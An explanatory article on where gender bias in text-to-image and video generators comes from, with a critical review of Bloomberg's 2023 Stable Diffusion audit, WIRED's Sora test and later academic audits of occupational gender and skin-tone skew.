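# Gender bias in generative AI: where it comes from and what journalists' investigations have found

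## What gender bias means here and how generative models are made

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new images or text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Gender bias in these models usually means that they show men and women in stereotyped proportions or roles. The prompt "a photo of a judge" doesn't specify the judge's gender, but the image has to show someone, and most viewers will see that person as a man or a woman. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified because it leaves out a visible trait that the model then has to supply. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on one of its image models, treats supplying missing details as a normal part of generating an image, since a finished picture has to make concrete whatever the prompt left vague.

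Gender bias in an image model shows up only over many pictures, so one picture of a male judge is not evidence of it. When the news organisation Bloomberg tested the image model Stable Diffusion in 2023, it found that 3% of the judges the model generated were women. Such a test, called an audit, sends many controlled prompts to a system and counts the results.

### How an image model is built

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney produce images from prompts. Stable Diffusion is the easiest to explain because its developers released the model and named the public data they trained it on.

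That data came from LAION's collection of billions of web images, each paired with a text caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that they started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt text, a short description that browsers show when an image fails to load and that screen readers read aloud to blind users. That gave them about 50 billion images. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to remove roughly 90% of the pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English text. After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the collection, LAION released a cleaned version in 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Bias can enter at this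 first step because the web holds the pictures that people chose to publish, and the judges in those pictures, for example, may not be representative of judges as a whole.

Developers filter the data further before training. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* says that, for this version, developers kept English-captioned pictures that were at least 512 by 512 pixels, probably had no watermark, and were rated above 5 for looks by a scoring program. Any filter that removes pictures of women and men at different rates changes the ratio the model learns from, as OpenAI found when it removed sexual and violent images from DALL-E 2's training data.

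Captions matter as much as pictures. Alt text is often poor, so developers of newer models supplement it. Google paired each Imagen 3 training image with its original caption and with synthetic ones written by its Gemini models. Both human and machine-written captions can introduce a skew, because captioning a photograph "female mechanic" instead of "mechanic" changes what the image model learns about the word "mechanic" on its own.

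The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. Early Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP for this, in a larger version that the developers left fixed during training. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that an encoder that ties "doctor" mainly to men has narrowed the result before image generation starts.

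The drawing works by removing noise. In training, the developers spoil each picture with random noise, by a rule that Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write as

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α_t sets how much of the picture remains at step t. (Stable Diffusion does this to a compressed version of the picture to reduce computation.) A neural network receives the noisy picture and the encoded caption and predicts ε, and training adjusts the network until its error is small. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically over 20 to 50 steps. Starting from different noise produces a picture of a different judge. Training can introduce bias even when it works as intended, because a network that fits its training pictures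 well also learns their proportions of men and women. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested four image models in *Strike a POSE* and found that the first 10 to 20% of steps settle the layout, and that in three of the four models the person's gender takes shape at about the same time.

At each step the software normally makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

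guided prediction = empty + s × (with prompt − empty)

This is guidance, a method Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). When s is 1, the prompt's prediction is used unchanged. The sample code from CompVis sets s to 7.5. A higher setting pushes the image to fit the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) documents that loss in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the setting rises from 3.5 to 7.5. It measured variety across a standard set of object categories, not gender. Still, the lost variety could well include the less typical judges, so guidance is another place where a skew could enter or grow.

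Most models go through more than one round of training. Stable Diffusion's developers made version 1-3 by training an earlier version for another 195,000 steps on the better-looking pictures. Developers can also tune a model on people's ratings of its images. This later training pushes a model toward the kinds of images that the people or program doing the scoring rated highly.

Finally, the product around the model can change the user's prompt before the model receives it, often without the user seeing the change. This is called prompt rewriting. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a version that records every change. A language model turns "a doctor" into variants such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the image model draws each variant in proportions the user has picked. Nizam and Davis report that the same mechanism works for gender. Rewriting can cancel or create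 a skew. It also makes auditing harder, because auditors see only the finished picture. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, prefer to speak of text-to-image *systems* because an outsider can seldom tell which component produced a given result.

### How a language model is built

Chatbots run on language models, which developers make in two broad stages. In the first, they train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given "The judge put on", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text is the first source of bias. If the judges in it are mostly men, the network will give "his" a higher probability than "her".

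How the software picks each word also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "his" has a probability of 70% and "her" 30%. If the software draws at those odds, about 30% of the judges will be women over many stories. If it always takes the likelier word, none will be. Most systems fall between these two methods, using a setting called temperature (T) that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the split of 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. Ho and Salimans compare guidance in image models to this kind of low-temperature sampling, and both raise the same concern about lost variety.

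A network that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so the second stage trains it on human preferences. Developers first show it examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bias can enter through the raters' expectations and their instructions. It can push answers toward or away from stereotypes, since a company may tell raters to mark stereotyped answers down. The finished product often adds hidden instructions before the user's message, which can also change the answer.

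A chatbot can leave a judge's gender unstated by writing "the judge" or "they" throughout, which is mostly impossible in a photograph.

### Who appears, how they appear, and who loses out

Representation bias is a skew in who appears in generated images, such as when 3% of the judges are women. Depiction bias is a difference in how the images show women and men, for instance in their clothing, age or smiling. Google found both when it tested Imagen 3. The company generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and used software to classify the people in them. Among images with a clear result, 36% showed a feminine-looking person, which is a representation bias. There was also a depiction bias in age, since 86% of the feminine-looking people appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of the masculine-looking people. Generating equal numbers of women and men would not by itself change that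 age difference.

Overall shares can be misleading even about representation. A model that drew only male judges and only female nurses would produce a 50–50 split across the two jobs. Google therefore also measured the percentage of prompts for which every image showed the same perceived gender. On its general set of prompts about people, that figure fell from 50% in Imagen 2 to about 15% in Imagen 3, while the masculine share fell only from 67% to 63%.

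To study depiction by itself, Chakraborty and colleagues specify gender in the prompt. They request a man and a woman in the same job, generate both pictures from the same starting noise, and record visual details the prompt did not specify, such as pose, gaze and held objects. They measure depiction bias for that job as the average difference between the two pictures over many such pairs. Typically the man is shown working while the woman poses. Counting the women would miss this bias, because the model drew a woman each time the prompt asked for one. An earlier survey, *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024), makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "context-to-gender" and "gender-to-context" bias.

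An unequal decision about a real person differs from both. If an employer uses a language model to rank applicants and it ranks the same résumé lower under a woman's name, a woman may lose an interview. A lopsided set of pictures of imaginary judges can do harm only by changing what viewers believe, and that effect needs separate evidence.

### Three baselines

Every claim of bias compares an output with some standard, its baseline. Investigators use three: equal shares, the real workforce, and the training data.

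Imagine that a model draws 100 surveyors and 30 of them are women. Imagine too that women are 30% of working surveyors in the user's country and 40% of the surveyors in the model's training pictures. (All these numbers are invented.) Against equal shares, the output is 20 points short of women. Against the workforce it is exactly right. Against the training data it shows bias amplification, meaning a skew in outputs larger than the skew in a named baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure this as

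A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in generated images and T the percentage in training images. For the surveyors A is 20 − 10, or 10 points. The formula has a blind spot: a job that went from 30% women in training to 70% in the output would score zero, so they leave out jobs where the skew changes direction. The score also depends heavily on which training pictures go into T. Much of the amplification they first found in Stable Diffusion went away once they used captions that resembled their prompts.

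Each baseline suits a different question. Equal shares needs no outside data, but it counts every departure from half as a fault, even one that matches the profession as it stands. Comparing the pictures with the workforce shows whether they are more skewed than the real profession, but only if the country is specified. A prompt such as "a photo of a judge" names no country, and audits tend to use United States labour figures. Early models did badly by that standard. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of the American figures. Comparing the pictures with the training data shows what the model itself added, but outsiders can do this only where the data is public, and a model that matches a skewed collection still produces skewed pictures.

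Nizam and Davis decline to say which target is correct and ask only that people declare the one they use, which seems the least an auditor can do. Auditors should also state how large a gap counts as a failure, but Smith and colleagues complain that most do not. With 100 pictures, chance alone can move a share of 30% by about nine points either way, so a gap of three or four points means very little.

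### Labelling people who do not exist

Audits record perceived gender, the gender that a human or software labeller assigns to a pictured person. The usual labels are man and woman, with some allowance for unclear pictures. Audits rely on perception because a generated picture of a judge shows no real person whose gender a reporter could ask about. Luccioni and colleagues add that appearance would not settle a living person's gender either.

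Software does most of this work in large audits. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues generated about 3.2 million images and dropped those with no person or with people of different perceived genders, which left 2,293,295. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single face for which CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 90%. CLIP had also helped to select the training data and encode the prompt, so if it shares a stereotype with the image model, the audit may not detect it.

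Dropping the unclear cases can change the measured share of women. With 60 men, 20 women and 20 unclear pictures, women are 25% of the labelled set, but their share of the whole could be anything from 20% to 40%. In practice the effect may be modest. Luccioni and colleagues ran two programs over images from three systems. One used a gendered word for 98% of the pictures and the other for only 46%, but with both programs, women made up about 30% of the pictures given a gendered word. That is somewhat reassuring, though the two programs were trained partly on the same image collection and might well make the same mistakes.

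The labels leave out non-binary people almost entirely. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that guessing from a face that someone is non-binary risks misrepresenting a marginalised group. Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid labels. They generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, with "non-binary person" among the options, and grouped the images into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which clusters the pictures of 146 professions fell into. The result is harder to interpret than a figure such as "3% women". Labelling also depends on conventional signs such as long hair and make-up. A short-haired woman in a plain robe may be counted as a man or excluded as unclear, so the labels are clearest for models that draw women in the most conventional way.

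## Bloomberg's 2023 test of Stable Diffusion

In June 2023, Bloomberg published "Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse", an investigation that found only 3% of the judges generated by Stable Diffusion were women. Data visualisation reporter Leonardo Nicoletti and technology reporter Dina Bass used the model to generate 5,100 pictures of people. They recorded each person's perceived gender and skin colour and compared the totals with United States government statistics. The Sigma Awards (2024), an international data journalism competition, chose the investigation as one of ten winners from 591 entries.

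### Why the reporters chose Stable Diffusion

The Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems* describes how Bloomberg's reporters noticed at the end of 2022 that more and more institutions were using generated images in advertising and entertainment, although outsiders had done very little testing of the models. The reporters needed a model they could run thousands of times. In *Yet Another AI Blind Spot* (2023), a Bloomberg podcast episode about the investigation, Nicoletti recalls downloading Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and writing a program that sent it the same prompts repeatedly. Stability AI, which distributes the model, lets anyone do this.

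Bass told Bloomberg's podcast that they left out OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the obvious alternative, because outsiders couldn't see its training data and OpenAI set tighter limits on its use. OpenAI had said it was working on representation, but Bass said "you kind of have to trust them".

Running a downloaded model also means that no surrounding product rewrites the prompt, so any skew in the pictures comes from the model and its settings. However, people who use an image generator through a company's website may see different results from Nicoletti's.

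### How the test worked

Nicoletti's prompts used the phrase "color photograph of" followed by one of 17 keywords. Fourteen of the keywords were jobs. The reporters classed seven as high-paying (architect, CEO, doctor, engineer, judge, lawyer and politician) and seven as low-paying (cashier, dishwasher, fast-food worker, housekeeper, janitor, social worker and teacher). The other three keywords were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Nicoletti's computer ran for a month to produce 300 pictures for each keyword, or 5,100 in total.

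Repeating each prompt many times makes the results more reliable. The podcast's host, Wes Kasova, tried a free image generator before the interview, asked for each of several jobs at least ten times, and got almost only men for CEOs and doctors. That result is suggestive, but a model that depicted 34% of judges as women would still produce ten men in a row about once in every 64 sets of ten. Ten pictures are also too few to distinguish a model that draws 3% women from one that draws 15%, while three hundred are enough.

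The reporters labelled gender by eye. According to *Stable Biases*, a summary of the investigation from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they sorted each person into "man", "woman" or "ambiguous". Labelling by eye avoids the circularity of labelling with CLIP, but a person who knows that a picture is supposed to show a lawyer may expect to see a man, and clothing can strengthen that expectation. Kasova noticed that the attorneys who looked like women often wore business suits and neckties.

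To classify skin colour, the reporters used a program that averaged the skin pixels in each picture and matched the result to one of the six categories of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. They counted three categories as lighter skin and three as darker. Nicoletti explained that they measured skin tone and not race because a generated person cannot say what race they are.

### What the model drew

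Overall, the pictures showed almost three perceived men for every perceived woman. The gap was widest in the well-paid professions. The table below shows the percentages from *Stable Biases* as numbers of pictures.

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women expected in 300 pictures | Women drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 34% | 102 | about 9 (3%) |
| Doctor | 39% | 117 | about 21 (7%) |
| Engineer | 14% | 42 | 1 |

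Chance doesn't explain the result for judges. If the model drew women at the American rate of 34%, batches of 300 pictures would contain 102 women on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.34 × 0.66), or about 8. The actual count of nine is 93 below that average, which is more than 11 standard deviations. At the observed rate of 3%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so more batches from the same prompt and settings would mostly contain between 1% and 5% women. Labelling mistakes don't explain the gap either, because the reporters would have had to class 93 women as men or as ambiguous for the true figure to be 34%.

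The pattern was less consistent for low-paid jobs. Women appeared more often than in the American workforce as cashiers, dishwashers, housekeepers and social workers, but not as janitors, fast-food workers or teachers. The excess can't have been very large in jobs where women already dominate. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), a later test of four Stable Diffusion versions, put women at 82% of American social workers, so a model could overrepresent them by at most 18 percentage points. It could underrepresent women among judges by as much as 34 points, and Stable Diffusion came very close to doing so.

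The combined results for gender and skin tone show that men with lighter skin were the majority in all seven high-paid jobs, while women and people with darker skin appeared more often in the low-paid ones. Nicoletti described the result as "a world of extremes" in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023).

Men with darker skin appeared in the crime pictures. More than 80% of the inmates and more than half of the drug dealers had skin tones in the three darkest categories, and the "terrorists" often had beards and head coverings of a stereotypically Muslim kind. An auditor who counted only men and women would have missed this. It's also harder to say what the crime pictures should have looked like. Governments publish figures on prisoners, but there is no census of drug dealers, and arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

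### Worse than which humans?

The headline compares AI with humans, but Nicoletti and Bass compared AI-generated pictures with the makeup of the workforce and didn't test any humans. The share of women among American judges results from decades of law school admissions, appointments, career choices and discrimination. It doesn't measure how biased people are when they imagine a judge. Bass said more precisely on Bloomberg's podcast that the bias was "worse than the real world". The numbers for judges, doctors and engineers fully support that.

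To test the headline as written, someone would have to ask people to picture a judge and then compare their answers with the model's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports the closest experiment. White men made up 85% of the financial managers Stable Diffusion generated, whereas participants who saw six faces, one of them a white man's, picked the white man as the most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time. That favours the headline, though choosing from a balanced line-up is a different task from producing a face from scratch.

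Image generators can also be compared with the pictures people publish. For *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues collected the first ten Google image results for each of 1,016 occupations from an American government database. Women made up 44.5% of the people in those pictures, close to their 46.8% share of American workers. The same wording produced 35% women in a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for realism, 23% in Midjourney and 42% in DALL-E 2. On this evidence, the generators were more skewed than the pictures people had put online, at least as Google ranked them.

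However, pictures can have nearly the right overall share of women and still put them in the expected jobs, as the earlier example of male judges and female nurses showed. This can be true of human-made pictures too. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) found that Google's job pictures followed the gender stereotypes of the occupations. "Even worse" is plausible as a claim about totals, but Bloomberg's data can't establish it.

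Bloomberg wrote that Stable Diffusion "amplifies" bias, which is correct relative to the American workforce, because the skew in the pictures is larger. The Sigma Awards committee went further when it praised the project, writing that models can amplify the biases in their training data. That may be true, but Nicoletti and Bass did not measure the skew in the training data. Nicoletti explained the result to Marketplace by saying that the internet is even more skewed than the world. If that fully explains it, the model added no skew of its own. Seshadri and colleagues' comparison with the training captions partly supports that reading.

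Stable Diffusion's pictures do reflect real differences between jobs. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of women in the model's pictures of a job and the share in American labour statistics. But a correlation can be high even when the errors are large. If women were 10%, 50% and 90% of three real professions and a model drew them as 0%, 50% and 100%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the pictures showed no women in the first profession and no men in the third. Stable Diffusion seems to behave roughly like this, mostly getting the order of the jobs right but exaggerating the differences between them.

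### One model and one way of asking

Bloomberg tested only Stable Diffusion, so its results can't support a claim about image generators in general. Zhou and colleagues compared three generators and found that the share of women in images from the least skewed was nearly double that from the most skewed. Some accounts of Bloomberg's test don't make clear that it covered a single model. The Sigma committee credited the reporters with prompting "text-to-image models", in the plural. The Online Journalism Awards' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, which describes a different newsroom's investigation of Midjourney, refers to Bloomberg's "more than 5,000 AI images" without saying where they came from.

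Bloomberg did not say which version of Stable Diffusion it tested, as Hammad and Sowah (2025) point out in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, so the test can't be repeated exactly. This probably matters less than it seems for the overall result. Gupta and Brown ran versions 1.5 and 2.1, both available to Nicoletti, on the same 20 jobs and counted 77.0% men from one and 77.3% from the other, though individual jobs can differ by more than that.

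The wording of the prompt is a more serious worry, because Nicoletti used one phrase throughout. Gupta and Brown tried five, including "a headshot of" and "a person working as". For a typical job, the standard deviation in the share of men across the five wordings was 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 12.0 in version 2.1. Some of this variation is likely to be noise, since they generated only 20 pictures per wording, and a share based on so few can easily be off by ten points. Even if all of it is real, a shift of ten points would still leave women far below 34% of the judges, though it could easily erase a small excess of women among the social workers.

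The two tests contradict each other on social workers. Bloomberg found a higher share of women than in the real profession, where about four in five are women. Gupta and Brown found that 71% to 80% of the social workers were men in three of the four versions they tested. Differences in wording may explain part of this, but the gender labels may also be unreliable. Gupta and Brown used a program called DeepFace, which always had to answer "man" or "woman". One author checked 50 of its answers and agreed with 48.

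Gupta and Brown also report that 40% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion XL, a later version, were men, which is odd because Hammad and Sowah got only women when they asked the same model for nurses. Gupta and Brown ran the model at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height its developers intended, which may have produced faces that were hard for the software to classify. Bloomberg's hand labels seem more reliable here. Still, the finding that women are overrepresented in some low-paid work is much less certain than the finding about judges, and it would be worth repeating with several wordings and human labellers.

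### Fourteen jobs

The reporters chose well-known jobs at the two ends of the pay scale, and the clear contrast they found depends on that choice. The low-paid list left out construction workers and mechanics. Gupta and Brown found that 97% to 100% of Stable Diffusion's construction workers were men, so adding a few such jobs would have made low-paid work look much more male. The high-paid list left out professions such as pharmacy, in which women are the majority in some countries. The ratio of almost three men to one woman therefore applies only to these keywords and isn't an estimate of how often Stable Diffusion draws women overall.

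Zhou and colleagues had a much wider selection and got a different pattern. They sorted their 1,016 occupations into five groups by how much education and training each job requires, from a group with a median income of $30,230 to one with $81,980. Men were in the majority in all five groups for both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but the majority shrank slightly as the jobs became more demanding. If the link between high pay and male faces were a general rule, it should have grown. (The women in the real workforce also become more numerous in the most demanding group, where they hold 59% of the jobs, so the model may fall just as far short of reality there.)

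This weakens Bloomberg's general statement about pay, but not its results for individual jobs. The model drew 9 women among 300 judges, and that count doesn't depend on which other jobs were on the list, so the investigation is probably better read as 14 separate findings than as one about pay. Prestige and stereotype may explain the pattern better than salary does. Hammad and Sowah noticed that "a person cooking in the kitchen" tended to produce women and "a chef" tended to produce men, though both prompts describe someone who cooks.

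Bloomberg's reporters asked for janitors and housekeepers separately, which gives each job a more meaningful baseline. Gupta and Brown used "cleaner", which could mean a janitor (29% women in the United States) or a maid or housekeeper (89%), so their baseline was an average of 46% that fits neither.

### American workers, worldwide pictures

Bass, unprompted, told Marketplace that American job data is "not a perfect comparison" because Stable Diffusion's training pictures come from all over the world. The developers of the early versions kept mostly pictures with English captions, and English-language websites presumably show many American workplaces, so the objection is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Even so, a user in Lagos or Manila who asks for a judge has no particular reason to want the American proportions.

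*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared generated images with both American and global labour statistics. In 25 jobs that men typically hold, the generators drew 11.9 percentage points more men than the American statistics would predict and 8.5 points more than the global ones would. Switching to the global baseline therefore reduced the apparent exaggeration by a little over a quarter. The exact numbers need some caution, because Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells tools for this kind of testing, and used four chatbots to look up the labour figures. But the smaller gap with the global baseline makes sense, since the global figures showed more men in those jobs than the American ones did.

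A correction of three or four points would hardly affect Bloomberg's main results, since the gap is 31 points for judges and 32 for doctors. A baseline with fewer women would matter more for engineers, where the gap is about 14 points. Even so, one picture of a woman in 300 would still be very low unless the profession had almost no women.

Bloomberg chose to compare the images with the actual US workforce rather than with an equal split between men and women. Women's share of judges falls 47 points short of an equal split in the model's images and 16 points short in the American judiciary. By using the workforce as its baseline, Bloomberg treats the 16-point gap as acceptable in generated images. Anyone who thinks a generator should show children a more balanced profession than the one that exists will find the investigation too lenient.

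### Skin tone beside race statistics

The comparison is weakest where the reporters matched skin tone against race. In the published article, 70% of the generated fast-food workers had darker skin, and the reporters pointed out that 70% of American fast-food workers are white. Many Americans who are not white have skin in the lighter half of the Fitzpatrick scale, so it would be a mistake to subtract the 30% of workers who are not white from the 70% with darker skin and report a gap of 40 points.

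*Stable Biases* reports that Nicoletti and Bass warned that skin colour is not the same as race or ethnicity and that comparisons between the two are not valid. The caveat is strange because they had just printed such a comparison. The distinction is also hard to keep up in conversation. On the podcast, Nicoletti summed up the high-paid jobs as pictures of "white men" and moments later explained why the analysis couldn't really deal with race.

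The measurement adds some uncertainty. Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and an average of pixels also depends on shadows, exposure and the colour of the light. If the model tends to draw prisoners in dim rooms and executives in bright offices, some of the difference in "skin tone" will be a difference in lighting. People also have trouble classifying skin tone from pictures. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* had people assign Fitzpatrick types to Google's job pictures, then split the scale into a lighter and a darker half, as Bloomberg did. 52% of the pictures counted as light and 10% as dark, and the labellers disagreed about the rest or could not assign a type. A program that averages pixels gives a skin tone even for unclear pictures, so its results look more certain than they are.

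The pattern remains despite these limitations, because lighting is unlikely to explain why light-skinned men were the majority in images of all seven high-paid jobs while four in five images of inmates showed people with darker skin. Bloomberg's data can support a ranking of its keywords by skin tone, but not an estimate of how far each one departs from the real population. The gender results have little or none of this problem, because the reporters compared perceived men and women with recorded men and women.

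### What Stability AI and Canva replied

Bass and Nicoletti sent their findings to Stability AI before publication. A spokesperson replied that all AI models have biases "representative of the data sets they're trained on". The spokesperson added that the company hoped releasing its models openly would help others measure bias and find remedies beyond changing the prompt. The company also said it planned open models trained on data from particular countries and cultures.

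In its reply, Stability AI accepts the finding and attributes the bias to the training data. That may well be right, but it isn't much of a defence, since somebody chose that data and decided how to filter it. The company's point about openness is stronger, because Bloomberg could run this test only after Stability AI had let people download the model, while OpenAI's secrecy prevented the same test of DALL-E 2. However, openness doesn't fix the copies already in use. National models would help a user who wants a picture of a Japanese courtroom, but they might replace one gender skew with several, each reflecting its own country's pictures.

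Canva, a design company that had built Stable Diffusion into its software, also responded. Danny Wu, its head of AI products, called fair representation an important issue and said Canva was working on it. A company like Canva controls the product around the model, so it can adjust prompts or switch models, options that Stability AI lacks once it has released a model.

Kasova asked whether users should take some responsibility and reject pictures they don't want. Bass agreed, but doubted that users could reliably get what they specified. That seems too pessimistic for gender, since image models usually draw a woman when the prompt asks for one. It is harder for users to notice that there is anything to correct. Kasova's generator returned four pictures at a time. Even if it drew women in proportion to their share of American judges, all four judges would be men about one time in five, so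 a user who sees four male judges has little reason to suspect the model.

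## The same test on other image and video generators

Bloomberg tested one model with one phrase, so its results don't show whether other generators behave the same way. Researchers and journalists have run similar tests on about forty image models and one video generator. Most of these tests also found too few women in jobs where most workers are men or the split is fairly even. The size of the gap varies widely, and a few tests found the opposite.

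### Two early audits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), by Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, came out before Bloomberg's article. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of", followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 pictures of each. Their software labelled every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female, while the software developers and chefs in the pictures were more heavily male than those in the American workforce. The model also drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white, although white people make up a larger share of American cooks than of chefs.

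To label the pictures, they used CLIP to convert photographs of people who had stated their own gender into numbers. They averaged the numbers for women and men separately, then gave each generated face the label of the nearer average. The method has no category for unclear faces and doesn't account for how close each decision was, so "100% female" could include some faces that a person would have hesitated to label.

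In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. They sorted 146 jobs into five groups by the share of American workers in each job who are women, and counted the generated pictures that fell into clusters typical of their reference pictures of women.

| Jobs, grouped by women's share of workers | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
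|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of women was close to the workforce's in the most segregated jobs at either end, and 11 to 15 points too low in the three groups between them. DALL-E 2, which Bloomberg's reporters had left out, did far worse, and underrepresented women even in jobs where they are a large majority. In July 2022, before this audit, OpenAI had announced a technique for making the people in DALL-E 2's images more diverse, but Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether the company was altering their prompts. Their figures are based on resemblance to reference pictures, so the three systems are easier to compare with each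 other than with the workforce.

Stable Diffusion 2 was more skewed than 1.4, an early hint that newer versions aren't necessarily fairer. Luccioni and colleagues also tested eleven popular models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion. Their results differed despite the shared base, so later training must also affect the gender balance.

### WIRED's test of Sora

In the policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues warned that users would find biased results even harder to deal with once generators made video. For *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), WIRED tested one such generator, OpenAI's Sora. With advice from researchers, its reporters wrote 25 prompts and ran each one ten times, for a total of 250 videos. They kept the prompts very short, such as "A pilot", to see what details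 Sora would add, and noted each person's perceived gender, skin colour and age group.

None of Sora's ten pilot videos showed a woman, while all ten flight attendants were women. The chief executives, college professors, political leaders and religious leaders were all men, and the nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were all women. The surgeons wore masks, but those whose gender the reporters could make out appeared to be men.

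Ten videos per prompt is a small number, which the reporters chose partly to limit the environmental cost. Suppose that Sora draws a woman with probability p each time it receives "A pilot". The chance of getting ten videos without a woman is then (1 − p)^10, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true share of women up to about 26%, or 31% by the stricter two-sided calculation. When none of n pictures shows a woman and n is larger than about 30, the limit is approximately 3 divided by n. It would be 3% for 100 pictures without a woman and 1% for 300.

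This matters when the real workforce is lopsided. The table below shows how often a generator that exactly matched the American workforce would produce what WIRED's reporters saw, based on women's share of workers in the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used.

| Job | Women in the US workforce | Ten Sora videos | Chance of this result if Sora matched the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 9% | no women | 39% |
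| Chief executive | 31% | no women | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | all women | 25% |
| Receptionist | 90% | all women | 35% |
| Childcare worker | 94% | all women | 54% |

The pilot result alone is not evidence that Sora exaggerates gender imbalances, because an accurate generator would produce ten male pilots in a row more than a third of the time. It would be much less likely to produce the chief executive result. The chance of it producing all five results together is about 1 in 2,250, so Sora almost certainly made these jobs more segregated than they are, but the test doesn't show by how much. Against a baseline of equal shares, each result is a clear departure on its own, because a generator that showed men and women equally often would produce ten people of a specified gender in a row only once in 1,024 tries.

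WIRED also reported that half the women in the job videos were smiling and none of the men were. This difference may partly reflect their jobs, because none of the jobs the magazine lists produced both men and women. The women were flight attendants, receptionists, nurses and childcare workers, whose employers often expect them to smile, while the men were flying planes and running companies. To separate gender from job, an auditor has to ask for a man and a woman in the same role, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for pose. The prompt "A person smiling", which avoids this problem by naming no job, produced nine women and one person whose gender was unclear.

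The people Sora generated varied more in skin tone. All of its political leaders were men, but half of them had darker skin. Most of its pilots, professors and flight attendants, however, had lighter skin.

Leah Anise, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told WIRED that bias affected the whole industry and that the company was studying how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts. OpenAI declined to give details. In its system card for Sora, which describes how it built and tested the model, the company acknowledged biased portrayals but argued that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". Overcorrection is a reasonable worry in general, but it is a weak defence of a generator that produced ten women out of ten for one cabin job and none for the other.

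OpenAI confirmed that Sora's videos don't depend on any information it might have about the user. Other products may behave differently. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Meta's image generator Emu for a politician over WhatsApp, 86% of the pictures included a Pakistani flag. A Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags. An audit of a product like that describes only the results for the account used.

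### Hundreds of jobs

Later audits of image models covered many more occupations. Girrbach and colleagues had five openly available models draw 200 pictures for each of 575 jobs, using five neutral wordings such as "a person working as" and "a colleague working as". American statistics give women's share of workers for 365 of those jobs. Men are the majority in 187 of them and women in 178. Converted from percentages into numbers of jobs, the comparison looks like this:

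| Model | Male-majority jobs drawn even more male | Male-majority jobs drawn less male | Female-majority jobs drawn even more female | Female-majority jobs drawn less female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 161 | 26 | 108 | 70 |
| Flux-Schnell | 165 | 22 | 113 | 65 |
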